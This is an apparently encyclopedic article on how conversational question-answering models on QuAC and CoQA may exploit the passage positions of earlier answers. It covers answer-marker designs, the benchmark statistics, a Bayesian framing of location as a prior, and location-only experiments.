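# Shortcut learning in conversational question answering: how models exploit the positions of earlier answers

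## How models answer a series of questions about one passage

In conversational question answering, a model answers a series of questions about one passage, and later questions may depend on earlier turns. The task belongs to machine reading comprehension, the branch of language processing that measures how well a program answers questions about a given text. The field grew quickly after 2018, when two research groups released large collections of such conversations, QuAC and CoQA. Most systems built for these datasets answer by selecting a span, a continuous stretch of the passage identified by its first and last words.

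*CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018) gives an example passage about Jessica on her birthday. One question asks how old she would be, and the answer, 80, comes from the words "she was turning 80". The next question asks whether she planned to have any visitors. The answer is yes, and the evidence, "Her granddaughter Annie was coming over", is in the next sentence of the passage. A program that always took the sentence after the last answer would find this evidence without using the question.

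Consecutive answers tend to lie close together in the passage, and many systems receive an answer marker, an extra input signal showing which passage words belonged to earlier answers. A system can therefore score well by using a positional shortcut, choosing an answer by its distance from an earlier one instead of by the content of the question and passage. Researchers disagree about how models use the markers. Some consider the location of the last answer legitimate context, because people do ask follow-up questions about what they have just heard. Others think models use it as a substitute for reading. A third view is that models use it mainly to rule out text that has already served as an answer. Distinguishing between these explanations requires some detail about the models' inputs and how researchers score their answers.

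### The task and its score

Write P for the passage, q_k for the k-th question, and H_k for the history, meaning the questions and answers that come before q_k:

H_k = {(q_1, a_1), …, (q_(k−1), a_(k−1))}

The model must predict the answer a_k from the passage P, the conversation history H_k and the current question q_k. For a span-selecting model, a_k is the positions in P of the answer's first and last words.

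Most such models make the prediction in much the same way. The network turns each passage word i into a vector T_i, a list of numbers that depends on the word, its neighbours, the question and whatever part of the history the designers supply. Training also fits a start vector S. In the version that Qu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *BERT with History Answer Embedding for Conversational Question Answering*, use, the probability that the answer starts at word i is

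P_start(i) = exp(S · T_i) / Σ_j exp(S · T_j)

where the sum runs over all words j. This function is the softmax. It turns arbitrary scores into probabilities that add up to one: three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A second vector gives P_end(i) by the same formula, and training pushes up the probabilities of the correct first and last words. To choose a span, the model FlowQA, which Huang, Choi and Yih (2018), in *FlowQA*, introduced, takes the pair of positions with the largest product of start and end probability, on condition that the last word comes at most 15 places after the first. FlowQA also computes a separate probability that the question has no answer. Other systems add a special token to the passage that stands for "no answer" and treat it as one more span to select.

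Under this formula, a word can get a high score because it fits the question or because it comes just after a marked answer, and the output looks the same either way.

Researchers then compare the predicted answer with a human reference answer using F1, which scores their word overlap from 0 to 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of reference words that are in the prediction). Suppose the reference is "her granddaughter Annie was coming over" and the model returns "Annie was coming over in the afternoon". The two share four words, so precision is 4/7, recall is 4/6, and F1 is 2 × 4 / (7 + 6) = 0.615, or 61.5. CoQA's scoring rule drops articles and punctuation, which removes "the" from the prediction and raises F1 to 66.7. QuAC's rule drops all stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "was".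 For a question without an answer, QuAC gives 100 for predicting "no answer" and 0 for anything else.

A question may have several valid answers, so QuAC and CoQA both include more than one reference answer per test question, and a model's score comes from its best match. Humans score an F1 of about 81 out of 100 on QuAC and 89 on CoQA.

### How QuAC and CoQA came about

For *QuAC*, Choi, He and colleagues (2018) paired crowd workers as student and teacher. The student sees the title of a section from a Wikipedia article and the article's opening paragraph, and asks questions to find out what the section contains. Only the teacher sees the section's text. The teacher must answer by selecting a span of at most 30 tokens (words or word-like units) from it, or reply that there is no answer. The teacher also signals whether the student should follow up. The conversation ends after twelve answered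 questions, after a third unanswerable one, or when either partner decides to stop.

When collecting CoQA, Reddy and colleagues let both the questioner and the answerer read the passage. The interface warned questioners when they typed a word from the passage, to keep them from copying its wording. The answerer highlighted a piece of evidence, which the interface copied into the answer box, and then edited that text into a natural reply. Each answer is therefore free text paired with an evidence span.

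| | QuAC | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | a section of a Wikipedia article, usually about a person | passages from seven domains, among them children's stories, news and school exams |
| What the questioner sees | section title and the article's first paragraph | the whole passage |
| Form of the answer | a span | free text with an evidence span |
| Questions in total | 98,407 | about 127,000 |
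| Questions per conversation | 7.2 | 15.2 |
| Average passage length (words) | 401 | 271 |
| Average answer length (words) | 14.6 | 2.7 |
| Unanswerable questions | 20.2% | 1.3% |

Much of the remaining difference between QuAC and CoQA comes from what the questioner can see. QuAC's students cannot read the text, so they ask open questions and sometimes ask about things it does not cover. *Learn to Resolve Conversational Dependency* (2021) finds that about half of QuAC's questions are non-factoid, while more than 60% of CoQA's can be answered with an entity or noun phrase. QuAC also has more questions like "anything else?", which students use when they do not know what to ask. Such questions contain almost no words to match against the passage.

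Answer length also affects how much the shortcut helps. QuAC answers are often whole sentences, so a model that finds the right sentence has usually found most of the answer. Choi and colleagues calculated that a system that always picked the correct sentence and always recognised an unanswerable question would score 72.4 F1 on the development set, against 80.8 for people. Any hint about which sentence contains the next answer can therefore raise a model's QuAC score substantially. On CoQA, where the typical answer is two or three words long, the model must still find the right words within the sentence.

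Span-selecting models can answer most CoQA questions, even though the dataset's answers are free text. Ignoring case and punctuation, two thirds of the answers appear word for word in the passage, and most of the others are "yes" or "no". Huang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which a span selector that can also output "yes" or "no" could in principle reach 97.8 F1. CoQA's evidence spans also give a location in the passage to answers such as "yes" that do not appear there. Chiang, Ye and Chen (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Content Understanding in Conversational Question Answering*, point out that these spans make the positions of earlier answers available on CoQA as well as on QuAC.

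### Gold history

To answer question 4, a model needs the answers to questions 1 to 3, which could be its own or those given by humans. Both benchmarks use gold history, in which every earlier answer is the correct human one. Even if the model got question 3 wrong, its input for question 4 contains the correct answer to question 3.

The convention is reasonable because the questioner wrote each question after reading the human answer to the previous one. Reddy and colleagues give the example of a conversation about an election, in which the questioner asks who a candidate's opponent is and is told "Ken Cuccinelli". The questioner then asks which party he belongs to, but would not have asked this if the answer had been "a Republican candidate". If the human answers are replaced, the recorded questions may stop making sense.

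The alternative is predicted history, in which the earlier answers are the model's own. Any system in actual use must use predicted history because the correct earlier answers aren't marked, and models that depend on those marks perform worse there.

### Ways of supplying the history

Gupta, Rawat and Yu (2020), in *Conversational Machine Comprehension*, sort the designs into three groups: those that append earlier turns to the current question as text, those that mark earlier answers in the passage, and those that pass on intermediate results from the model's earlier computations. Some models combine these methods. The designs differ a good deal in how much information they give the model about the positions of earlier answers.

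The simplest way to give a model the conversation history is to put earlier questions and answers in front of the current question. SDNet, a Microsoft model (Zhu, Zeng and Huang, 2018), does this with the last N questions and answers. It adds one symbol before each question and another before each answer, then treats the whole string as a single long question. On CoQA's development set, SDNet scored 69.4 F1 with no history, 76.7 with one earlier turn, 78.0 with two and 77.4 with three.

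This input includes the words of earlier answers but doesn't directly give their positions, so the model can recover a position only by matching those words to the passage. SDNet has a feature that flags passage words occurring in the question, and since the earlier answers are now part of the question, it should flag their words too, but these matches are a noisy clue to position. In the birthday passage, "80" is easy to find, but "Jessica" occurs three times in the first few sentences, and an answer of "yes" matches nothing. Chiang and colleagues had to add a position feature to get a version of SDNet that used positions.

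Choi and colleagues built their QuAC baseline by extending BiDAF++, an existing model for single questions, to mark where earlier answers appear in the passage. They attached a marker embedding, a small learned vector that identifies the words of the previous k answers, to the vector of each passage word. With one earlier answer marked in the birthday passage, only the words "she was turning 80" would carry the marker. They also added the turn number to the question. They tried prepending the earlier questions but left them out after seeing no gain in initial experiments.

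The no-history baseline is a BiDAF++ model trained on only the current question and the passage. It scored 51.8 F1 on QuAC's development set. Marking one earlier answer raised the score to 59.9, and marking two or three raised it to 60.6. The model never received the text of earlier questions, so the whole gain of eight or nine points came from the markers and the turn number. Location may not explain all of this gain, because marking an answer's words in the passage shows the model what the answer was as well as where it was. Separating the two effects would take a further experiment.

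FlowQA has a marker as well, in its barest form: one bit per passage word, set to 1 if the word appeared in one of the previous N answers and 0 otherwise. Its main novelty is the flow layer. Picture a grid with a row for each question and a column for each passage word. The cell c(i, j) holds the vector for word j while the model works on question i. The layer first runs along each row, where a recurrent network (a BiLSTM, which processes a sequence in both directions) lets neighbouring words influence each other:

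ĉ(i, 1), …, ĉ(i, m) = BiLSTM(c(i, 1), …, c(i, m))

It then runs down each column, where a second recurrent network (a GRU, here running forward only) carries information about one word from earlier questions to later ones:

f(1, j), …, f(t, j) = GRU(ĉ(1, j), …, ĉ(t, j))

Each cell passes both results, ĉ(i, j) and f(i, j), to the next layer. According to *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022), this incorporates the conversation history more deeply than appending question-answer pairs does.

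Huang and colleagues give an example of how this can help, using a story whose narrator loses his father and later rescues a cat. Late in the conversation, the models are asked "What did he feel?" BiDAF++ answered "lonely", which fits the father's death near the start of the passage. The conversation had by then reached the closing lines about the cat, and FlowQA took its answer, "rescued each other", from those lines.

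The flow layer also carries information about location, though less explicitly than the bit does. It keeps a separate memory for each word in the passage, so information about earlier questions stays tied to particular positions. When Huang and colleagues plotted how that memory changed from one question to the next, the largest changes were in the part of the passage being discussed, and their location shifted with the topic.

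They also removed FlowQA's components one at a time to measure how much each contributed. On QuAC, where answers are long and the questioner cannot see the passage, using a single bit to mark the last gold answer raised F1 by 5.2 points, from 59.0 to 64.2. Removing the flow layer while keeping the bit lowered F1 by 2.1 points. On CoQA, the flow layer contributed more than the bit, adding 3.7 points compared with 1.2.

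History answer embedding, or HAE, adds the marker to BERT, a language model that Google pre-trained on large amounts of text. BERT represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as the sum of three learned vectors, which encode the token itself, its position in the input, and whether it belongs to the question or the passage. Qu and colleagues add a fourth vector, which takes one of two values depending on whether the token was part of an earlier answer. Because BERT computes each token's representation from the tokens around it, the marker also affects the representations of unmarked tokens nearby.

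On QuAC's validation set, BERT without history scored 54.4 F1. Prepending earlier questions and answers raised this to 62.0, prepending only the answers gave 61.8, and HAE gave 63.1. Because the two prepending variants scored almost the same, Qu and colleagues concluded that the earlier questions contribute little. HAE also worked better with long histories, scoring highest with five or six earlier turns. Prepending scored highest with one or two and then dropped steeply, because BERT's input has a fixed length and a longer history leaves less room for the passage. The BERT model that Chiang and colleagues later examined combines the two methods by prepending earlier questions as text and marking earlier answers in the passage.

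HAE has only two values, so it cannot distinguish the latest answer from one given six turns ago. *Attentive History Selection for Conversational Question Answering* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) introduces positional history answer embedding, or PosHAE, which numbers the earlier answers by how many turns back they lie. For question k, the words of answer i get the embedding with index k − i, and words outside the history get index 0. For question 6, then, the words of answer 2 carry index 4, and those of answer 5 carry index 1. Qu, Yang and colleagues report a significant improvement over HAE and say that the numbering lets the model capture "the spatial patterns of history answers in context". Of all these designs, PosHAE gives the model the most explicit information about location, because it marks the exact words of each earlier answer and the order in which the answers were given.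 This makes a rule such as "start just after the words with index 1" very easy to learn.

A later paper, *On the Robustness of Dialogue History Representation in Conversational Question Answering* (2022), proposes a prompt-based method inspired by highlighting earlier answers in the passage. *A Survey of the State-of-the-Art in Conversational Question Answering Systems* (Perera, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) reviews more recent systems, which vary mainly in how much history they use. Some use a fixed number of recent turns, some use all earlier turns, and others select turns for each question. Many are now built on large language models, which usually receive earlier turns as plain text and in that respect are closer to SDNet than to PosHAE.

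### What a shortcut is

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In one example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but drops to random guessing when the shapes can appear anywhere, because it learned the locations instead of the shapes.

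At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Testing on similar pictures cannot reveal which rule the network has learned. The same problem occurs with text. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers filtered a set of restaurant reviews so that every review that mentioned ambiance was positive and every other review was negative. A model trained on this set learned to predict a positive verdict from the mention of ambiance, and only the reviews that had been filtered out could reveal this. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) makes the general point that a random split into training and test data cannot detect a shortcut, because the shortcut is present in both parts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) finds that newer models have the problem too, with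 large language models relying on accidental correlations between a sentence's syntax and its subject area.

Conversational question answering allows the same kind of shortcut. If the next answer usually lies near the last one, the pattern holds in both the training and test data, and the gold markers point to the right part of the passage. A model could then score highly on the benchmark by reading carefully, by following a rule about distance, or by some mixture of the two. To find out which, a researcher has to break the correlation between the positions of successive answers and measure how the score changes.

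This case is less clear-cut than the example of the stars and moons, however. The corner of the picture has nothing to do with being a star, but the place of the last answer can matter a great deal to what a follow-up question means. Someone who asks "What happened next?" is referring to a point in the story, and a careful human reader would start from that point too. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". Whether a model with answer markers relies on position is easiest to see when the question calls for one sentence and the distance from the last answer favours another.

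## The view that an earlier answer's location is legitimate evidence

The people who built these datasets, and those who later designed answer markers for them, had a good reason to give models the location of earlier answers, because a follow-up question often leaves out most of what it is about. Reddy and colleagues examined 150 CoQA questions and found that only 30.5% could be understood on their own. About half referred back with a word such as "he" or "it", and another 19.8% referred back without any such word. In one conversation the questioner asks when Sirisena will be sworn in, is told "6 p.m. local time", and then asks only "Where?" A news story can mention many places, so the best guess is one mentioned close to "6 p.m. local time".

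An earlier answer's location can help identify which of several true answers the questioner wants. Huang and colleagues discuss a CoQA story in which the singer Susan Boyle will perform for the pope in Glasgow. The story names a hymn and a show tune that she will sing before the Mass, and its last sentence adds that she will sing a farewell song as the pope leaves for London. The questioner asks where the pope is flying to, and then "What will Boyle sing?" Taken alone, the second question has three correct answers. The reference answer is the farewell song, which is in the same sentence as the previous answer, "London", but BiDAF++ returned the hymn.

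Huang and colleagues think this happens more in QuAC, where an open question may have several valid answers and the one the teacher picks can change what the next question means. They use this to explain why marking the last gold answer helped FlowQA much more on QuAC than on CoQA. The explanation is plausible, but a model that just selected text near the marker would also gain more on QuAC, because finding the right sentence earns most of the score on that dataset.

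### How answers move through a passage

Choi and colleagues checked whether QuAC conversations move through the text in order. They cut each Wikipedia section into 12 chunks of equal size, roughly a sentence or two each, and recorded which chunk held each answer. The next answer was most often in the same chunk as the last one or in an adjacent chunk. Early questions mostly had answers near the beginning of the section and later questions near the end, and the fewest answers came from the middle. Most conversations drew answers from only three to six of the 12 chunks.

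CoQA shows much the same pattern. Reddy and colleagues divided each passage into ten chunks and found that the conversation usually stayed in one chunk or moved to a neighbouring one, gradually approaching the end of the passage. CoQA's questioners could see the passage and work their way down it. QuAC's students couldn't see the text, so their conversations must follow it for some other reason. Biographies tend to be chronological, and people probably ask about a life in that order too. The teachers may also have contributed, since they could see the text and chose which part to use when answering an open question.

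Answers tend to be near earlier ones, but not always. Yatskar (2018), in *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, sorted the questions about 50 passages from each dataset by how they relate to the conversation. In QuAC, 55.3% of the questions drilled down into the current topic, 35.4% shifted to another topic, and 5.6% returned to an earlier one. The last answer's location should be a good guide for questions that drill down and a poor one for returns. For topic shifts, it depends on whether the new topic starts nearby in the passage.

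Markers help less on CoQA than on QuAC, even though 72.0% of CoQA's questions drilled down and only 21.6% shifted topic. If markers helped only because people follow up on what they have just heard, one might expect them to help more on CoQA, so how often people follow up can't be the whole explanation.

### Predicting answers from location alone

To find out how much location is worth by itself, Choi and colleagues built a baseline that uses none of the words in the question or the earlier answers. It rests on a transition matrix, a table of how often answers move from one part of the text to another. They kept the 12 chunks and added a special one for "no answer". For each pair of consecutive answers in the training set, let i be the chunk of the first and j the chunk of the second. Counting the pairs gives N(i, j), and dividing each row by its total turns the counts into probabilities:

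T(i, j) = N(i, j) / Σ_m N(i, m)

The baseline answers a new question by finding the row for the previous gold answer's chunk and using it to choose the next chunk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 training answers lay in chunk 4. Of the answers that came next, 310 were also in chunk 4, 240 were in chunk 5 and 30 were in chunk 9. Then T(4, 4) = 0.31, T(4, 5) = 0.24 and T(4, 9) = 0.03. After an answer in chunk 4, the most probable choice is chunk 4 again, whether the student asks "Why?" or "Where was she born?"

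The table compares this baseline with others that Choi and colleagues tested on QuAC's development set. The text-matching baseline uses InferSent, a pre-trained sentence encoder, to pick the sentence most similar to the question.

| System | Uses the question's words | Uses the last answer's location | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentence | no | no | 15.7 |
| Text matching | yes | no | 21.4 |
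| Always "no answer" | no | no | 22.7 |
| Transition matrix | no | yes | 31.8 |
| Transition matrix, told which questions are unanswerable | no | yes | 43.0 |
| BiDAF++ without history | yes | no | 51.8 |
| BiDAF++ with one earlier answer marked | yes | yes | 59.9 |
| Humans | yes | yes | 80.8 |

The transition matrix ignores the question entirely, yet it scores 31.8, double the score of a random sentence and ten points above text matching. A logistic regression that combined word matches, each sentence's length and position, and features from earlier turns reached only 34.3.

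Some of that score comes from unanswerable questions, however. Always replying "no answer" scores 22.7, so 22.7% of the scored questions have no answer. When the transition matrix is told which ones they are, it gets all 22.7 points. The other 20.3 points of its 43.0 come from the 77.3% of questions that have answers, an average of about 26 F1 on each. Choi and colleagues also report how often a system does at least as well as the average human. By the same arithmetic, the transition matrix does so on about 6% of the answerable questions.

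Coarse chunks also lower the score. In the development set, a chunk is about 37 tokens long and the average answer about 12. A system that returned the whole correct chunk would have perfect recall but a precision of about one third, for an F1 of about 50. The baseline's low score on answerable questions therefore understates how often location points to roughly the right place.

Choi and colleagues concluded that location helps but is "not sufficient". The transition matrix beat the other simple checks, and BiDAF++ gained eight points when one earlier answer was marked. But the matrix scored only 43.0, even with the unanswerable questions identified in advance. That is almost nine points below a BiDAF++ model that read the text without being given the last answer's location, and far below human performance.

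These numbers make it very unlikely that BiDAF++ reached 59.9 by using location alone. They are compatible with a model that relies on the passage's content for some questions and on distance from the earlier answer for the rest.

### Distance and difficulty

If models depend on location, they should do worse when the next answer is far from the last one. Choi and colleagues plotted scores against this distance, counted in chunks, and found that both model scores and human agreement fell as it grew. A long jump usually means the student has changed the line of questioning, perhaps because the teacher advised against following up, and people find these questions harder to answer consistently. But the models' scores fell significantly more than human agreement did.

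This fall does not prove a positional shortcut, because at least part of it must come from the questions themselves. BiDAF++ without history also got worse with distance, even though it had no information about where the last answer was, and the version with two marked answers handled small jumps better. The repeat attack removes the effect of different questions by keeping them fixed and duplicating passage text to move the answers apart.

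BiDAF++ with markers matched or beat the average human on 6 percentage points more of the questions when the teacher had recommended following up than when the teacher had advised against it. The no-history model showed no such difference. Choi and colleagues say the models differ because the no-history model cannot use the location of the previous answer.

One would hope to see this pattern in a model that uses context properly, because the marker helps most when the conversation stays on the same subject. But a model that always looked near the last answer would show the same pattern.

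### What markers add to a stronger language model

Qu and colleagues, who designed HAE, the marker for BERT, could test their idea on a much better reading-comprehension model than BiDAF++. They compared four versions of BERT, differing only in how they received the history, on QuAC's validation set. In the table, the question column gives the percentage of questions on which the model did at least as well as the average human. The conversation column gives the percentage of conversations in which it did so on every question.

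| History given to BERT | F1 | Questions at human level (%) | Conversations at human level (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| Earlier answers, prepended as text | 61.8 | 57.5 | 4.7 |
| Earlier questions and answers, prepended as text | 62.0 | 57.5 | 5.4 |
| Earlier answers, marked in the passage (HAE) | 63.1 | 58.6 | 6.0 |

HAE gained 8.7 points over BERT without history, and prepending the earlier answers as text gained 7.4. BERT can also recover the position of a prepended answer by matching its words to the passage, so the 1.3-point difference measures only the advantage of a ready-made marker over that matching, not the whole value of location. Measuring that requires training a model with the text of the earlier answers removed, as Chiang and colleagues did.

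BERT's short input may also have put the prepended history at a disadvantage, because the added text crowded out the passage. *On the Robustness of Dialogue History Representation in Conversational Question Answering* avoids this problem by rebuilding the methods on Longformer, a language model designed for long inputs. Prepending the history as text then scored 65.8 F1 on QuAC, against 68.9 for HAE and 69.8 for PosHAE, which also numbers the turns. The markers' lead on QuAC was larger than it had been with BERT, but the same study finds that they do much worse on new subjects.

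The designers did not assume that the last answer is always the right place to look. In their paper on history selection, Qu and colleagues cite Yatskar's figures on topic shifts and returns, and warn that the most recent turns can be unhelpful or even harmful. Their example is a conversation about the country singer Lorrie Morgan, which starts with her musical career and moves on to her first stage appearance at 13 and the band she led at 16. The seventh question returns to her musical career, so the earlier answer that matters is the first one, six turns back.

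Their solution was to let the model learn how much weight to put on each turn. The model, called HAM (for history attention mechanism), encodes the passage once for every earlier turn, each time marking only that turn's answer. Token m then has several vectors, t_1(m), t_2(m) and so on, one for each turn. HAM combines them into a weighted average:

w_i = exp(D · t_i(m)) / Σ_j exp(D · t_j(m))

t(m) = Σ_i w_i t_i(m)

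Here D is a vector learned in training, and a larger w_i means that turn i has more influence on how the model represents the token. HAM scored 65.7 F1, but only 61.1 when Qu and colleagues weighted all turns equally. In the Morgan conversation, HAM correctly gave larger weights to some tokens of the first turn. That example was hand-picked, but the 4.6-point drop was measured on the whole validation set. The drop supports the idea that earlier answers are useful evidence whose value changes from one question to the next.

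### Location as a prior

Bayes' rule gives the argument for using location a precise form. Lewis and Fan (2019), in *Generative Question Answering*, built a model for single questions that chooses the answer a with the largest value of p(a | c) × p(q | a, c), where c is the passage and q the question. The first factor is the prior, the probability that a is the answer before the model has seen the question. The second is the likelihood, the probability that someone would ask this question if a were its answer. In a conversation, both also depend on the history:

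p(a | q_k, P, H_k) ∝ p(a | P, H_k) × p(q_k | a, P, H_k)

The location of the last answer belongs in the prior over where the next answer will be, which Choi and colleagues' transition matrix roughly estimates. The likelihood covers the content of the question and whatever the history reveals about whom a pronoun such as "she" refers to.

Without a conversation, the prior is a weak predictor of the answer. On SQuAD, a large collection of single questions about Wikipedia passages, Lewis and Fan's prior scored 16.1 F1 by itself, while the full model scored 83.7. Earlier answers can make the prior much more informative, and a system that ignored them would make avoidable mistakes.

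Take an invented biography of a violinist, with invented probabilities. The last answer, in chunk 4, was about her tour of Italy, and the student now asks, "Did she receive any prizes?" There are two candidates:

- In chunk 5, the text describes how the tour ended in Rome, where critics named her concert the best of the year.
- In chunk 9, it mentions that she received several prizes for her recordings.

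The second candidate, the recordings, fits the wording better. If the likelihood of the question is 0.02 for the concert and 0.06 for the recordings, content favours the recordings by 3 to 1. The priors from the invented transition matrix above are 0.24 for the concert (chunk 5) and 0.03 for the recordings (chunk 9), so location favours the concert by 8 to 1.

Concert: 0.24 × 0.02 = 0.0048

Recordings: 0.03 × 0.06 = 0.0018

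If one of these two must be the answer, the concert has a probability of 0.0048 / 0.0066, or 73%. Its location rightly outweighs the other candidate's closer match in wording. Over many questions like this one, a model that went by wording alone would be wrong almost three times out of four.

Now suppose the conversation comes from a setting where people jump around more, and the next answer is equally likely to be in either chunk. With a prior of 0.10 for both, the products are 0.002 for the concert and 0.006 for the recordings, so the recordings have a probability of 75%. A model that had learned the old prior would still choose the concert, and would be right only a quarter of the time. For this question, the concert is the better choice only if its true prior is more than three times that of the recordings.

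A model can also go wrong when its prior is correct, if it gives the question too little weight. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a factor β can stand for the weight on the question:

score(a) = log p(a | P, H_k) + β · log p(q_k | a, P, H_k)

With β = 1, putting these scores through a softmax gives exactly the probabilities from Bayes' rule. With β = 0, the question has no effect, as in the transition matrix. Suppose the student instead asks, "Did she receive any prizes for her recordings?", and content favours the second candidate by 100 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, the recordings are still favoured by 12.5 to 1, despite the 8 to 1 prior against them. But with β = 0.4, the 100 to 1 counts as only 100^0.4, or 6.3 to 1, which is too little to overcome the prior, so the model chooses the concert. A model like this has a positional shortcut even if its estimate of where the next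 answer will be is perfect.

Lewis and Fan give grounds to doubt that ordinary training leads to a β close to 1. Most question-answering models learn the probability of the answer directly, without a separate likelihood for the question. Once any clue makes the right answer nearly certain, the training loss is close to zero, so further training does little to teach the model what the rest of the question means.

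Lewis and Fan tested this with small sets of SQuAD questions whose answers were all numbers, all dates or all people. Each training passage contained only one item of the relevant kind, so a model could learn to pick "the number" and ignore everything else in the question. The test passages contained several. On the questions about numbers, BiDAF, the single-question model that BiDAF++ extends, scored 42.1 F1. Lewis and Fan's prior scored 45.5 without using the question. Their full model, which has to account for every word of the question, scored 67.6. The results for dates and people were similar.

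QuAC's training data should have a weaker effect of this kind. In Lewis and Fan's training sets, the clue always determined the answer, but in QuAC the location of the last answer usually leaves several sentences that could contain the next one. A model that learned only the distance between answers would still have a high training loss, which it could lower only by using the question and the text.

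## The view that models use location in place of reading

A model can have good reason to look near the last answer and still learn too little from the rest of the conversation, and Chiang and colleagues suspect that this happens on QuAC. The dispute is over whether the models need the content of the earlier questions and answers or only the answers' locations. Nobody doubts that the models use the passage and the current question, since Choi and colleagues' transition matrix, which uses neither, scored far lower.

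Chiang and colleagues used two kinds of experiments to separate models' use of location from their reading of the text. In some, they withheld part of the conversation history during both training and testing, to measure what a model can learn to do without. In others, they trained the model normally and withheld information only during testing, to measure what the trained model depends on.

### Training with location alone

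In the training experiments, Chiang and colleagues compared three versions of each model. The full version received the usual history, and the no-history baseline received none. The location-only version received no earlier questions, and its passage had zeros in place of the words of earlier answers, so it had the positions of those answers but not their text.

In the slides for their talk, Chiang and colleagues use a passage about the philosopher John Rawls, who derives two principles of justice. Earlier questions have covered the first, the Liberty Principle, and the student now asks, "What is another principle?" The location-only model gets the sentence that introduces the two principles, then a blank, the word "which", another blank, and the rest of the text. It has to use this and the current question to find the description of the second principle, which comes further down.

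The last column of the table gives the share of the gain from history that location recovers by itself:

share = (F1 location-only − F1 no history) / (F1 full − F1 no history)

For FlowQA on QuAC, this is (62.4 − 54.1) / (64.4 − 54.1), or 8.3 / 10.3. "SDNet with location" is SDNet with the added position feature.

| Dataset and model | Full history | Location only | No history | Share recovered |
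|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC, FlowQA | 64.4 | 62.4 | 54.1 | 81% |
| QuAC, BERT | 63.6 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 83% |
| CoQA, FlowQA | 76.9 | 71.5 | 63.4 | 60% |
| CoQA, SDNet | 76.4 | 74.0 | 68.3 | 70% |

On QuAC, adding the text of all earlier questions and answers to models that already had the locations of those answers raised scores by only 2.0 points for FlowQA and 1.4 for BERT. On CoQA, it raised them by 5.4 points for FlowQA and 2.4 for SDNet. Each score is an average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of less than half a point.

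Chiang and colleagues conclude that a high score on the benchmarks does not require understanding the conversation, because a model that never saw the conversation's content can get one. They argue in their slides that a model with no access to the content has no understanding of it. The location-only model sees the passage with blanks, while the no-history baseline sees all of it, yet the location-only model scores seven or eight points higher on QuAC. This criticism of the score is hard to fault, since a better score need not come from a better grasp of what the two people have said to each other.

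The location-only model still has some information about the content. In the Rawls passage, the words before the first blank mention two principles, and the question asks for "another" one. A careful reader could work out that the blank described the first principle and look for the second. Chiang and colleagues argue that the surrounding words cannot easily make up for the missing text, and that BERT cannot recover a missing sentence. They are right about the exact wording, but answering a follow-up question may require only the topic.

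Recent language models make this kind of inference in a different task. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models the answer options of multiple-choice questions without the questions. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on a set of school science questions. The researchers read a sample of the written reasoning from three of the models. Some of it relied on superficial cues, such as picking the odd number out, but the models often tried to guess the missing question and then answer it. When they did this, the guess matched the real question 83% of the time if they chose the right option and 9% of the time if they chose a wrong one. FlowQA and the BERT of 2019 are much weaker models and may not reason like this. Still, a good score on part of the input does not by itself prove that a model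 used a crude rule.

Blanks can also reveal more than the experimenter intends. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes how an image classifier retrained on partly masked pictures can learn to predict the label from the mask itself. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, the blanks mostly reveal the locations of earlier answers, which the researchers meant to keep. But the blanks also show how long those answers were, and a two-word answer suggests a different kind of question from a thirty-word one.

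### A sufficient cue and a cue in use

The location-only FlowQA and the full FlowQA are different networks with different training. The location-only model's score shows that location is enough to reach 62.4 F1. The full model, which reaches 64.4, has both location and content and could be using either one to answer many of the same questions.

Researchers have debated the same reasoning in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) supports another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Models given only the hypothesis do surprisingly well, and many people took this to mean that models given both sentences ignore the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on SNLI, a large dataset for the task. A RoBERTa model (a relative of BERT) given only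 the hypothesis got 70% right, compared with 91% for one given both sentences.

They then took examples that a simpler model had answered correctly, usually without needing the premise, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would keep its old answer and be wrong. The full model got between 76% and 90% right for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to supported, so the hypothesis still influenced its answers. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong score on partial input is a warning sign that a full model might ignore the rest, but doesn't show that it does.

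Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, found that whether models ignore part of their input depends on the dataset. They replaced one part of the input with the same part of an unrelated example and counted how often the model changed its prediction. On MNLI, another inference dataset, models changed it only 47% to 82% of the time, so they often relied on the hypothesis alone. On SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, they changed it at least 97% of the time, even though models trained on partial input also do very well there. But a question and an unrelated passage share few words, so a model could pass this test just by checking for shared words, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge.

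For QuAC, the closest equivalent of Srikanth and Rudinger's test would be to rewrite the marked words without moving the marker. If the earlier answer about Rawls were rewritten to describe the second principle, the correct answer to "What is another principle?" would be the first. A model that used only the marker's location would still give its original answer.

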